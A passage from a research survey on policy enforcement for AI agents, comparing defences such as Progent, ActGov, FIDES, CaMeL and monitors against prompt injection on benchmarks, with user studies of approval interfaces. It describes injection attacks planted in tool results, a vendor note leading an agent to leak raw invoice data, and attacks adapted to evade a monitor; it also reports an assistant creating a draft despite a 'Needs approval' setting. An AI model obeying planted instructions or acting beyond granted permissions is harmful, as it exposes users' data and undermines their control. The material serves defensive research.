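Most of the other measurements concern prompt injection. AgentDojo, the most widely used benchmark for this work, gives an agent tasks in banking, Slack, travel booking and office software, and plants an attacker's instructions in the tool results. The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker's goal is achieved. It needs to be read alongside the completion rate, because an engine that refuses everything also has an attack success rate of zero. ASB is a similar benchmark with ten scenarios. AgentDyn is newer, and its legitimate tasks often require the agent to follow instructions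 from third parties, so a policy cannot simply treat everything the agent reads as untrusted.

| System | Tested by | Benchmark and model | Attack success, without → with | Unattacked tasks completed, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Progent team | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | About the same |
| Progent | Progent team | ASB, GPT-4o | 70.3% → 3.9% | About the same |
| Progent | ActGov team | AgentDojo, DeepSeek-v4-pro | 6.1% → 0.8% | 87.8% → 81.6% |
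| Progent | ActGov team | AgentDyn, DeepSeek-v4-pro | 8.6% → 1.4% | 76.7% → 21.7% |
| ActGov | ActGov team | AgentDojo, DeepSeek-v4-pro | 6.1% → 0.0% | 87.8% → 75.5% |
| ActGov | ActGov team | AgentDyn, DeepSeek-v4-pro | 8.6% → 0.7% | 76.7% → 60.0% |

In Progent's tests, a language model wrote each task's policy and the software accepted every proposed expansion, a deliberately lenient setting. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, attack success on AgentDojo fell to zero. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few to read. On ASB, Shi and colleagues traced most of the remaining failures to attack tools with names and descriptions much like those of legitimate tools. Their handwritten policies brought the rate to zero there too, but they had the advantage of knowing which tools belonged to the attacker, which an operator won't know.

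The ActGov team's rerun is valuable because outsiders ran Progent. It confirms that Progent stops attacks but casts doubt on the claim that it barely reduces task completion. On AgentDojo, the loss depended heavily on the model, at six percentage points with DeepSeek-v4-pro and 26 with GPT-4o mini. On AgentDyn, Progent lost most of the tasks with all four models. However, rivals have little reason to tune a competitor's system, and two other defences in the same comparison, CaMeL and ACE, completed none of the AgentDyn tasks with any model. Those zeros may be due as much to how Zhang and colleagues adapted the systems as to the systems' design.

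ActGov's own results also probably overstate how well it would handle new tasks. GPT-5.5 refined its policies over ten rounds, with human review, using half of each benchmark's attack cases, and the team tested them on the other half. The completion rates on AgentDyn all fit a denominator of 60, the benchmark's full set of user tasks, so the policies were probably developed on the same tasks, paired with other attacks. When the team applied policies developed on AgentDojo to AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but task completion fell from 76.7% to 10.0%. An office that buys such a system is closer to this case, at least until someone refines the policy on the office's own work.

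Low starting rates also limit how many attacks a defence can prevent. With DeepSeek-v4-pro on AgentDyn, about 24 of 280 attacks succeeded without any defence and two succeeded with ActGov, but ActGov also reduced the number of unattacked tasks the agent completed from 46 to 36 out of 60. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a successful attack would do. Progent's paper shows a similar pattern for models with stronger defences of their own. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8% of the time with no policy and 0.5% with one. Rates from different papers are not comparable, though. GPT-4o mini started at 3.6% on AgentDojo in the ActGov tests, while GPT-4o, a model of the same generation, started at 39.9% in Progent's.

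*Bounded Agents* (2026) avoids this dependence on the model. Its experiment inserts the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, as if the attacker controlled the model completely, so the result reflects only the enforcement layer. Four of the failures (22%) came from a rule missing from the policy. A determined attacker would look for such omissions, whereas AgentDojo's planted instructions are fixed in advance. AgentDojo also gives the agent no shell, so it doesn't test detours like the refund script.

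### Results beyond prompt injection

Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec's rules prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by agents that write and run code, on prompts covering 25 types of vulnerability. The rules also eliminated the hazardous actions in ten categories of household-robot tasks and the traffic violations in a set of driving scenarios. These are good results for known hazards, but they provide little evidence about hazards that no rule covers.

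The VeriWeave Govern evaluation is the clearest example of a system tested against answers its own designers defined. As Mohsenzadegan and colleagues acknowledge, the reference answers for its synthetic cases follow the same rules about evidence and review that the engine enforces, so its near-perfect score there mainly confirms that the code does what its design specifies. The runs with one part removed are more useful. The engine wrongly allowed 28.7% of cases without the check for required evidence and 21.2% without the rule that denials take precedence.

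On the 150 cases that people labelled, the rule engines VeriWeave, Cedar and Open Policy Agent each referred to a person 30 of the 80 actions that both annotators would have allowed. All three therefore scored 80%, against 97% for Gemma. None of the four allowed an action that the annotators would have stopped. The engines' identical scores suggest that the fault lay in the policy they shared, and the team warns against blaming the engines for a coarse policy.

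IBM's results for its CUGA agent are weak evidence about enforcement, because the gains came mostly from better guidance. With the open model GPT-OSS-120B, success on the back-office tasks rose from 46.2% with no policies to 71.8% with two and 78.2% with five. Shlomov and colleagues credit three kinds of policy, but only the kind that blocks unsuitable requests at the start works regardless of whether the model follows instructions. They attribute none of the gain to the approval gate. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of enforcing a rule from the effect of telling the agent about it, because the agent without policies never received this guidance in any form.

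Other teams have also found, as Microsoft did, that fixed rules add little delay. Wang and colleagues found that AgentSpec adds a delay of milliseconds. VeriWeave's complete service, including evidence checks and logging, averaged 10 milliseconds under light load, though with 32 simultaneous requests one in twenty took longer than 109 milliseconds. In the same study, Open Policy Agent averaged 1.9 milliseconds per decision, Cedar 8.6 and the language model Gemma 1,340. Cedar's developers had found Cedar faster than Open Policy Agent. The results probably differ because the VeriWeave study set the engines up differently. When ActGov needs a language model to fill in a record, it has to wait for the model, so it takes longer than its rules alone would.

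### Microsoft's and Amazon's products

Microsoft (2026) released the Agent Governance Toolkit as open source in April 2026, and it remains in public preview. The toolkit checks each call against written rules, scans tool descriptions for planted instructions before the model receives them, and inspects what the tools return. Evaluating the rules is fast, but Microsoft reports that messages between agents on different machines take 5 to 50 milliseconds, including identity checks and network time. Microsoft also says that the toolkit does not isolate the agent from the operating system, for which it recommends containers and network restrictions, and does not detect when individually permitted calls cause harm in combination.

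The Agent Control Specification, which the toolkit's next version will adopt, lets a company write a rule once and use it across frameworks. Otherwise, a company that uses three frameworks has to write the same rule three times, because each framework has its own hooks. One file states which policy applies at which of eight points: when the agent starts and shuts down, when it receives input and gives output, and before and after each model call and tool call. The policy can allow, warn, deny or escalate. In Microsoft's example, a single rule blocks email to outside addresses and returns the same denial in a Python program and a Node program.

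The specification requires a safe outcome if the policy, evidence gathering or verdict processing fails. But the application still has to carry out the verdict, and the adapters attach through each framework's existing hooks. A shared rule file therefore makes the rules consistent but does not block the refund script's route. Two applications can also reach different decisions under the same file if one includes less in its snapshot.

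Amazon enforces policies at the gateway. AWS's documentation, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, describes a Cedar engine that checks every request passing through an AgentCore gateway and logs each decision. The service left preview in March 2026. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), security and compliance teams can set rules without changing the agent's code. AWS advertises "strong guarantees", which is fair for traffic through the gateway, but the guarantees don't cover an agent that holds a service's credentials and can reach it another way.

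AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced in June 2026 that these policies can use results from Bedrock Guardrails, Amazon's tool for detecting harmful content and exposed personal data. This detection relies partly on trained classifiers, which make mistakes. A rule that blocks calls when the detector finds personal data will do so consistently, but it won't block calls where the detector misses the data.

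These documents describe how the products should work. Microsoft adds speed measurements, and *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, a third-party guide, counts 992 conformance tests. Those tests check whether the software matches Microsoft's specifications, not whether agents do less harm. Neither company's documents report how often an agent still causes damage or fails at its task when the policy is in force. The nearest outside evidence is a study by Mohsenzadegan and colleagues, who ran Cedar and Open Policy Agent outside either company's product, on cases where the researchers had already filled in the facts.

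## Violations that no single tool call reveals

Suppose a customer persuades the shop's agent to issue her twelve refunds of 45 dollars each. Each refund is below the 50-dollar limit, so the policy engine allows all twelve calls, and she receives 540 dollars, more than a supervisor could approve in a single payment. The engine applies the policy correctly to each call, but the policy has no condition on what the agent has already done.

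### Limits that count earlier calls

The shop can add a rule that requires approval once a session's refunds total more than 200 dollars. If $c$ is the amount already refunded and $a$ the amount of the proposed refund, the engine returns "ask" when

$$c + a > 200$$

The shop pays out 180 dollars in the first four refunds. The fifth would bring the total to 225, so the runtime holds it for a supervisor. The rule therefore limits the loss without preventing it. If the supervisor approves the fifth refund, every later one in the session also needs approval, because the total stays above 200. Another rule could deny any refund that takes the total past 500. It would stop the twelfth, since eleven refunds come to 495.

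The shop also has to decide whether to keep totals by session or by customer. A session total resets when the customer opens a new chat, and a limit on it would interrupt an agent that serves several honest customers in one session. A total per customer over 30 days avoids both problems, but the runtime then needs the shop's payment records as well as its own log.

A running total can also be out of date by the time the payment goes through. Suppose the total is 135 dollars and two refunds of 45 arrive at once. Each check reads 135, computes 180 and allows the call, and the total reaches 225 with no approval. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, call this stale authorization and test it with 256 simultaneous transfers against a budget with room for 50. When the application passed the current total to Cedar with each request, about 81 transfers went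 through on average. Their system, MasuGate, ties each check to the payment that follows it and let through exactly 50. A single lock on all transfers was equally correct, but it makes unrelated transfers wait for one another.

Human approval lengthens the time between check and payment from milliseconds to minutes or hours. While the supervisor considers the fifth refund, other refunds may use up the money. The runtime can reserve the amount while she decides, or it can check again after she answers, which may mean refusing a refund she has just approved. In Peng and Wu's simulated purchasing workflow, which used scripts instead of a language model, Microsoft's toolkit completed about 72 purchases per run, and about 13 of them relied on a budget or stock level that had changed since the check. The toolkit's built-in cost limit held. The failures involved budgets and stock levels that the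 experiment kept in an outside database, so they show the need for operators to connect such data to the check more than they show a defect in the toolkit's rules.

Some tasks need a policy that checks the order of tool calls and what earlier calls returned. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a policy engine from Google, gives the example request "refund the person who sent me money last week". A list of permitted tools would have to include the payment tool, and the agent could then pay anyone any amount. A Sapien policy can require the agent to read the transaction history before it pays, and restrict the payment to a sender and amount found there.

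Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checked whether each policy allowed any sequence of calls that reached the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, Sapien's policies ruled out 93 to 95% of attacks, depending on the model, compared with 83 to 87% for a list of permitted tools. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, they ruled out 64.6% with Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared with 32.4% for the list. The agent completed nearly as many Toolathlon tasks as it did without a policy, but the average task took 679 seconds instead of 548. The team wrote the Toolathlon attacks itself and aimed them at tools the task required, where a list of permitted tools is weakest. This explains part of the gap between the two methods on Toolathlon, though a real attacker would probably target the same tools.

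Most attacks that got past Sapien depended on what the agent wrote into a file or message. A rule about order and amounts can check whether the agent read a spreadsheet before sending an email, but not what the attachment contains.

### What a file inherits

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only summary totals. A vendor's note contains planted instructions, and the agent follows them by copying raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks to email the file to the auditor. The user has permitted the email tool and the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary, but the email would contain the raw data she said must not be sent.

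The paper's term for this is a cumulative violation, because a reviewer can recognise it only by relating the proposed call to earlier steps. To detect it, software has to record data lineage, meaning which files and records went into each new one. When the agent writes a new artifact $z'$ after reading inputs $z_1, \ldots, z_k$, the monitor that Hossain and colleagues built applies the rule

$$\mathcal{L}(z') \supseteq \bigcup_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}(z_i)$$

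where $\mathcal{L}(z)$ is the recorded ancestry of $z$. The new file keeps the ancestry of everything the agent read to make it, and with it the restrictions on that data. Renaming report.csv or copying it to another folder changes nothing. The rule is deliberately cautious: it adds the invoice rows to the file's ancestry even if the agent read them and used none of them.

Before an action with outside consequences, the monitor works out the action's effect, such as the transfer of a file descended from raw invoice rows, and compares it with the user's restrictions. It returns one of three verdicts:

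$$V = \begin{cases} \text{unknown} & \text{if the lineage record is incomplete} \\ \text{violation} & \text{otherwise, if the effect breaks the policy} \\ \text{allowed} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The monitor reports "unknown" when it lacks the evidence to reach a verdict, so that missing evidence isn't mistaken for evidence of safety. For example, it reports "unknown" if the agent produced the attachment with a program that the monitor cannot observe.

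Ancestry alone cannot show whether the invoice file is permitted, because the agent also computes the permitted totals from the raw rows. If the monitor blocked everything with raw rows in its ancestry, the user could never send the summary she asked for. Hossain and colleagues therefore have the monitor check how the agent derived the file, so that it can treat a sum differently from a copy. This requires a record of which operation the agent performed, which is much easier to establish for a spreadsheet formula than for a paragraph written by a language model.

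### Labels that travel with the data

Security researchers call the general technique information-flow control. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, connects its use in agents to work by Denning from 1976. Software attaches a label to each piece of data, combines the labels whenever it combines the data, and checks them before anything leaves the system. A confidentiality label can list the people who may read the data. Data made from two sources may go only to people who may read both:

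$$R(z') = R(z_1) \cap R(z_2)$$

If only finance staff may read the raw rows, while finance staff and the auditor may read the cover note, only finance staff may read a file that combines them. An integrity label records whether the data could have come from an attacker, and one untrusted input makes the result untrusted.

Nobody can reliably trace which part of a language model's input affected its output, so once an agent has read one email from a stranger, the software has to treat everything the model proposes afterward as possibly influenced by that email. A strict policy would then block every consequential call for the rest of the task. FIDES and CaMeL, the two best-known designs, avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

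*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built around an ordinary agent loop. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation so far, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can forward three emails to a colleague by naming the variable, without reading them. If the task requires a summary, a separate model with no tools reads the emails and puts the result in another variable. If the next step depends on the content, the separate model can return a yes or no. An attacker can still influence that answer but can't use it to pass instructions to the main model.

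CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, plans the whole task in advance. A privileged model receives only the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a Python program that completes the task (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). A quarantined model without tools processes whatever the program retrieves. Planted text can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it cannot add a new call. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), an interpreter tags each value with its sources and permitted readers as the program runs, and checks those tags against the policy at each tool call.

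In the invoice case, CaMeL's program would read the invoices, have the quarantined model produce totals, and email the result. The vendor's note could not add a step that copies raw rows into a file. It might still trick the quarantined model into returning raw rows instead of totals, and then only a check of the tags could stop the email. But correct totals would have the same tags, so someone has to decide in advance which results may be sent despite their sources. Security researchers call this decision declassification when it releases confidential data, and endorsement when it accepts untrusted data as safe to act on.

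Both designs can also still leak information. A program might email the word "high" if a secret total exceeds a million dollars and "low" otherwise. Neither word contains secret data, but the recipient learns whether the total exceeds that amount. FIDES does not prevent such leaks because Costa and colleagues judged that a policy strict enough to do so would rule out too many calls. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) likewise finds that tags like CaMeL's are insufficient for some plans if they track the data but not which branch the program takes. CaMeL has a strict mode intended to close this gap, but the paper does not model it. Labels also don't establish that content is true, so an attacker can still write an email that manipulates its own summary.

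### Protection and lost tasks

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent. Once Costa and colleagues enforced the labels, no attack that broke the policy succeeded. FIDES without the policy check let 21 attacks through, so hiding data stopped most attacks but not all. The team had labelled as untrusted every field that at least one AgentDojo attack targets. This is a clean test of enforcement, but an operator has to label data without knowing where the attacks will come from.

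Averaged over AgentDojo's four settings, the undefended agent completed about 84% of tasks and FIDES with its policy completed about 50%. With the same policy but no hidden variables, the basic agent completed about 42%. The paper's main reported gain of 8 points is over this restricted agent, and it rose to 16 points with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model. A better model can't recover some of the lost tasks. Many of the banking tasks, for example, tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to prevent.

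Papers disagree about how much CaMeL reduces task completion. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it as stopping nearly all AgentDojo injections with comparable task performance. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a test of CaMeL's released code, run through an adapter. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 unattacked tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) also reports a large loss, with CaMeL completing 18 of 48 tasks when its policy checks were on. Both reruns come from teams with a competing design, as does the ActGov comparison in which CaMeL completed no AgentDyn tasks. Since both reruns found a large loss, CaMeL probably reduces task completion substantially, but the exact figures depend on how each team adapted the code.

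More recent models seem to lose less task success. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL with five models on a benchmark in which a coordinating agent delegates professional tasks to four specialists. Success fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The main difficulty is that the privileged model has to write code to handle tool results it hasn't seen, so the team had to add a description of each tool's output format. They ran CaMeL without security policies, and any calls blocked by such policies would have added to the loss.

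The same work found that CaMeL's protection of individual agents does not automatically extend to a group of agents. Text that one agent treats as untrusted can reach another as if it were the user's request. The proposed remedy sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, but loses a further 3.2 points on average.

Token use differs greatly between the designs. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports a token overhead of 1.88 times for a CaMeL-style system and 29.6 times for a FIDES-style one. The FIDES-style system sends the full history back to the planning model at every step, while CaMeL plans once.

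Losses also grow as a task proceeds, because restrictions spread and never lapse on their own. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this "label creep" by passing labels between agents in networks of different shapes. Fewer calls ended up with a sensitive label when agents could communicate directly instead of through intermediaries, and when only a few designated agents had the sensitive tools. Splitting the work among more agents also helped, but in some layouts the number of connections to monitor grew with the square of the number of agents. No layout stopped the spread completely. The simulation contained no language model and counted restricted calls instead of failed tasks, so it doesn't measure how much work an office would lose.

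An operator who wants to recover more tasks therefore has to let someone relax labels. The agent in *The LLMbda Calculus* lets a programmer specify when it may endorse untrusted data. It completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL with policy checks, but was measurably less secure. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) proposes PRUDENTIA, which gives the planning model the policies and the current label so that it can choose a plan that avoids violations. PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data once, instead of approving each call that follows from it. For confidential data, it still asks the user to approve individual calls, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on who receives it and why. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) still lists principled ways of relaxing labels as an open problem.

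### Showing a reviewer the history

When a human reviewer makes the decision, they need to know how the attachment came about. An ordinary approval request shows only the next action, which looks harmless in the invoice case. A complete log contains the evidence, but the reviewer has to find the two or three relevant entries and connect them.

Hossain and colleagues designed an interface called the Cumulative Consent Ledger (CCL) to make this connection. It quotes the user's original restriction at the top. Below are the file's history and the exact tool, file and recipient, all taken from the monitor's record rather than the agent's description. Just above the buttons is a short statement that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that the proposed email would send it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the log entries behind this statement, but she must decide for herself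 whether the email breaks the restriction.

The team tested CCL on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, with 20 using each of four interfaces. After two practice rounds, each volunteer made 12 decisions, for 960 in total. Half of the requests were malicious. The scenarios covered email and calendars, cloud documents, and procurement, with workflows of up to 12 steps.

| Interface | What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
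|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | Short description of the action | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | Description and the call's arguments | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | Arguments, restriction and events in time order | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| CCL | Same facts as the full log, connected | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

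Most of the improvement came from giving people the evidence. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 points lower with the full log than with the conventional prompt. The further drop from the full log to CCL tests the paper's main idea, because both gave people the same facts, but it is much less certain. The estimated drop was 7.9 points after adjusting for task type, workflow length, trial order, and differences between participants and scenarios. The 95% credible interval includes zero, running from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more.

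The team did not preregister the analysis and describes it as exploratory. The paper does not mention random assignment, and with 20 people per interface, a few unusually careful volunteers could shift a group's result. CCL users approved two fewer legitimate requests than log users, so some of the drop may have come from greater suspicion of all requests. The evidence that CCL saves time is a little stronger. The estimated saving is 5.4 seconds per decision, with an interval that just excludes zero. Both detailed interfaces took about twice as long as the conventional prompt and scored 43 to 44 on a workload questionnaire, against 27 for the prompt.

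CCL did not help users catch violations that depended on a chain of steps. The group using CCL and the group using the full log each approved 7 of 30 such requests. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single sentence may compress a long chain too much and that a small diagram of the file's ancestry might work better. Thirty decisions per group are too few to settle this. All the statements in the study were accurate, so it can't show whether people would notice a wrong one.

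### Testing the monitor behind the interface

In practice, the monitor has to find a violation before CCL can describe it. Hossain and colleagues tested this separately on 120 checkpoints where the proposed action would break the user's policy. The monitor detected 107 (89.2%), returned "unknown" for six and missed seven. It caught 38 of the 40 violations visible in the call itself, but only 69 of the 80 that depended on earlier steps. On 120 legitimate checkpoints, it raised five false alarms and returned "unknown" twice. The checkpoints were five scripted variants of each of 24 scenarios, so all 240 together provide less independent evidence than 240 separate scenarios would.

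The team then used the monitor as a gate that blocked any action labelled "violation" or "unknown" without asking anyone. The share of malicious runs that ended in an unauthorised effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for an agent built on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 48.3% to 5.8% for one built on Qwen3-8B. With the gate, each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. Both models are small and old by 2026 standards, but the gate checks the proposed action whichever model produced it. A more capable agent might still find longer routes to the same effect, and the monitor is weakest on those.

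Removing parts of the monitor shows how much each one contributes. Without the links between files, it caught 48 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, and without memory of earlier events it caught 16. Without the user's restriction to compare against, it caught 30 and raised false alarms on 15 of 120 legitimate actions, up from 5. A generic warning about sensitive actions would therefore be a poor substitute for recording what the user forbade.

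When the team adapted its attack strategy to the monitor in advance, detection fell to 60 of 80. When the monitor received only part of the event record, detection fell to 51 of 80. The gate still prevented most of the harm because it also blocked unknown cases, but the agent then completed only 76.7% of its legitimate tasks. Results will probably be closer to these figures for an operator whose agent uses tools that the monitor cannot see. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending unknown cases to a person and stating what evidence is missing, but they did not test whether people decide those cases well.

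## Who writes the rules and whether those rules protect people

Hossain and colleagues' monitor can catch the emailed invoice file only because the user had said that the auditor should receive nothing but totals. Software enforces whatever rules it has, so the protection depends on who writes them, what that person knows about the task, and how much effort they are willing to make. The rules can come from an organisation's security staff, the user, a language model that drafts them, or software that predicts a user's choices from earlier ones.

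### One policy for everyone, or one per user

The shop writes the refund policy, which applies to every customer's conversation. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, call this a product-level policy. Security staff who write one can study the tools, test the rules before release and ban an action outright, but they can't know what each user wants. In Michael and Roesner's example, a rule lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. The rule blocks a traveller who wants to book through a small specialist service, and it still lets the agent send an airline the details of someone who never wants to share her passport. They therefore argue for user-level policies, which can differ between users.

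This argument is strong for a personal assistant like Yue's email agent and much weaker for the shop, where a customer who could set the refund limit would have good reason to raise it. Michael and Roesner recognise that a customer-service agent has to serve people with conflicting goals without letting any one of them determine its permissions. Some products support both kinds of policy. Yan notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepts allow, ask and deny rules and also supports centrally managed policies.

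### Twenty-one proposals and five products

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposals for user-level permissions from 2024 to 2026. Eight were peer-reviewed papers, twelve were preprints and one was an open-source program without a paper. For each proposal, they recorded how the user states a policy, how the software translates that statement into an internal policy, and how it enforces that policy. Some proposals use several approaches and count more than once.

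| Step | Approach | Proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the policy | Plain language | 6 |
| | Fixed choices, such as "always", "once" or "never" | 5 |
| | Security labels | 3 |
| | Structured rules | 2 |
| | The user's own code | 1 |
| | No way to state one | 5 |
| Deriving the internal policy | Use the user's policy exactly as written | 9 |
| | A model predicts it from the request or context | 7 |
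| | A model translates the user's statement | 4 |
| | Fixed code translates the user's statement | 2 |
| Enforcing it | Ordinary code | 12 |
| | A model writes the enforcement code | 4 |
| | A model judges compliance | 3 |
| | The user judges each action | 3 |

Every proposal pursues at least one of three aims. Twelve try to spare the user effort, eleven give their policies a formal basis, and twelve enforce their policies deterministically. Michael and Roesner conclude that no proposal fully achieves all three. This is because plain language takes little effort but needs a model to interpret it, and someone has to learn to write structured rules like Progent's, which need no interpretation. According to the survey, AC4A and PRUDENTIA come closest, but AC4A lacks a concrete formalism and PRUDENTIA asks its user too many questions.

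The survey's own lists, however, place a system called FORGE under all three aims. FORGE's users write in plain language, a model translates this into formal rules, and ordinary code enforces them. Michael and Roesner do not explain why FORGE falls short, so the gap may be narrower than they claim. But if the model misreads an instruction such as "don't send my passport to strangers", the code will enforce the wrong rule.

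None of the 21 proposals proves that its enforcement code is correct. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allow changes only between sessions, so users can't withdraw access in the middle of a long task.

For the commercial half of the survey, Michael and Roesner tried five agents in May and June 2026. They created new accounts, granted access to a Gmail account or a folder, and repeated simple tasks under each available setting. ChatGPT's chat mode requested approval for every action that fell under a permission, and they found no way to approve anything in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, offered no permission settings and used Gmail freely. OpenAI's coding agent Codex had a clearly marked option to let a model review actions. The option was off by default and applied to either every tool in a session or none.

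Claude's chatbot let users set a tool's permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Under "Needs approval", it created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log marked the call as not requiring approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this on at least three occasions and reported it to Anthropic. An unsent draft does little harm, but the user had chosen to be asked first, and the only stricter setting was to block the tool. Michael and Roesner infer that a model had silently reviewed the action. Claude's explanation that it had inferred permission from the request fits this, but a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence. They also found no way within the app to withdraw access to a folder from an existing session in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent.

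Users of these products mostly had to choose between frequent prompts and automated review they could barely inspect or adjust. All five products are closed and change quickly, so some findings may be out of date. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the companies, because many of the 21 proposals are research prototypes that have never had to satisfy paying users.

### Rules that a model drafts

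ActGov, the enforcement layer from Zhang and colleagues, uses a language model to write most of the policy before the agent is deployed. The model receives tool descriptions and records of attacks and legitimate tasks. It returns rules in a restricted format that software can evaluate using facts such as whether an action sends data outside and where the recipient's address came from.

The solver Z3 then searches for a case in which the draft breaks a security requirement that a person has fixed in advance:

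$$\exists\, r, v:\; \text{Domain}(r) \,\wedge\, P(r, v) \,\wedge\, \neg A(r, v)$$

Here $r$ is a possible combination of facts, $v$ is a decision, $P(r, v)$ means that the policy gives that decision for those facts, and $A(r, v)$ means that the decision meets the requirement. Suppose the requirement forbids sending messages to addresses taken from untrusted content, and the model has drafted a rule that lets the agent send email during travel bookings. The solver would return a counterexample in which the policy allows an outgoing email to an address from a web page. The model then revises the draft and the solver rechecks it until no counterexample remains. Administrators then confirm the rules, and ActGov applies them unchanged.

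The solver can't detect an overly strict policy, because a policy that denies everything would satisfy any requirement that only forbids things. ActGov therefore also runs the draft on sample tasks. A legitimate task that fails points to an excessive rule, and an attack that succeeds points to a missing one. The drafting model's instructions allow it to use evidence from attacks only to restrict permissions. This is a sensible precaution, since the model reads the attackers' text and could be manipulated by it. The instructions also forbid exceptions for individual test cases and call for the smallest repair that works.

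The published catalogue contains 19 rules, of which only eight apply to both benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. One rule stops the agent from reading a bank balance before it pays a bill unless the task requires checking the balance, and the facts available to the rules include whether the agent is in the middle of verifying a GitHub account. The rules' close fit to particular benchmark tasks probably helps explain why policies developed on one benchmark blocked so much legitimate work on the other.

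ActGov stopped nearly all attacks whichever model drafted the rules, but the share of tasks the agent completed varied widely. On AgentDyn, the agent completed 60.0% of tasks with a human-reviewed policy that GPT-5.5 had refined over ten rounds. It completed 53.3% with a policy that DeepSeek-v4-pro drafted over five rounds without review, and only about 30% with policies that Qwen3.6-flash and MiniMax-M2.5 produced the same way. These figures don't show how much human review helped, because the reviewed policy also came from a different model, with more rounds and more training data. Zhang and colleagues also didn't test whether the administrators who confirm a policy would notice a bad rule in it.

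### Predicting what a person would choose

Another way to spare users effort is to learn their rules from earlier answers. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests this on decisions about personal data, such as whether an agent may give someone's passport number to a travel tool.

The study recruited 205 people in the United States through Prolific and excluded two. Participants imagined training a personal assistant and answered 20 permission questions in areas such as health, travel and finance. For each piece of data, they could choose to share always, share this time, refuse this time or refuse always. Five of the 20 questions included data the task didn't need, and a warning reminded participants that the agent or its tools might collect too much.

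All but 3% of participants granted access to unnecessary data at least once. They shared such data 78% of the time when they wrongly believed it was necessary, and about 38% of the time even when they had correctly judged it unnecessary. They were more careful with sensitive details, and sometimes withheld ones that the task required, such as a passport number.

Wu and colleagues then built a predictor from two parts. A recommender system infers what a user would choose from the choices of people who gave similar answers. OpenAI's o3-mini then predicts whether the user would share the data, based on the recommender's most confident suggestions and the user's own earlier decisions, age group, education and attitudes to privacy. It also outputs a confidence level, so that the agent could send doubtful cases to the user.

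The predictor was right on 85.1% of all requests. On the 25.9% of requests where it was most confident, it was right 94.4% of the time. Its accuracy was 66.9% when it had no earlier decisions to learn from, and rose to 77.7% when it had decisions from one to four of the person's earlier queries.

Of the 7,563 decisions in the test set, 5,244 were grants, so a program that always answered "share" would be right 69.3% of the time. Without any history, the predictor was slightly less accurate than that program, although it did refuse some requests. With a full history it was clearly better, but it still granted 15.2% of the requests that people had refused. Its accuracy was lowest for payment details, where mistakes matter most. It was right only 59.1% of the time there, mainly because it refused requests that people would have allowed.

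The test probably also overstates the predictor's accuracy. Wu and colleagues counted only "always" and "never" answers and left out everyone who gave such answers in fewer than five scenarios. The predictor was therefore never tested on cases where people wanted to keep deciding for themselves, which may be the hardest ones in practice.

Accuracy here means agreement with what people chose, so a perfect predictor would reproduce a person's oversharing along with her considered preferences. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) advises against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because they may reflect fatigue. The researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, and found that permission decisions depended on an action's scope and risk, how well it fitted the task, and the environment the agent was running in. An approval given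 in one setting may therefore be a poor guide to another. Yan describes a similar finding from Janus, a system that turns one decision into a broader rule. With simulated users, a rule that suited one case did not always fit a later one.

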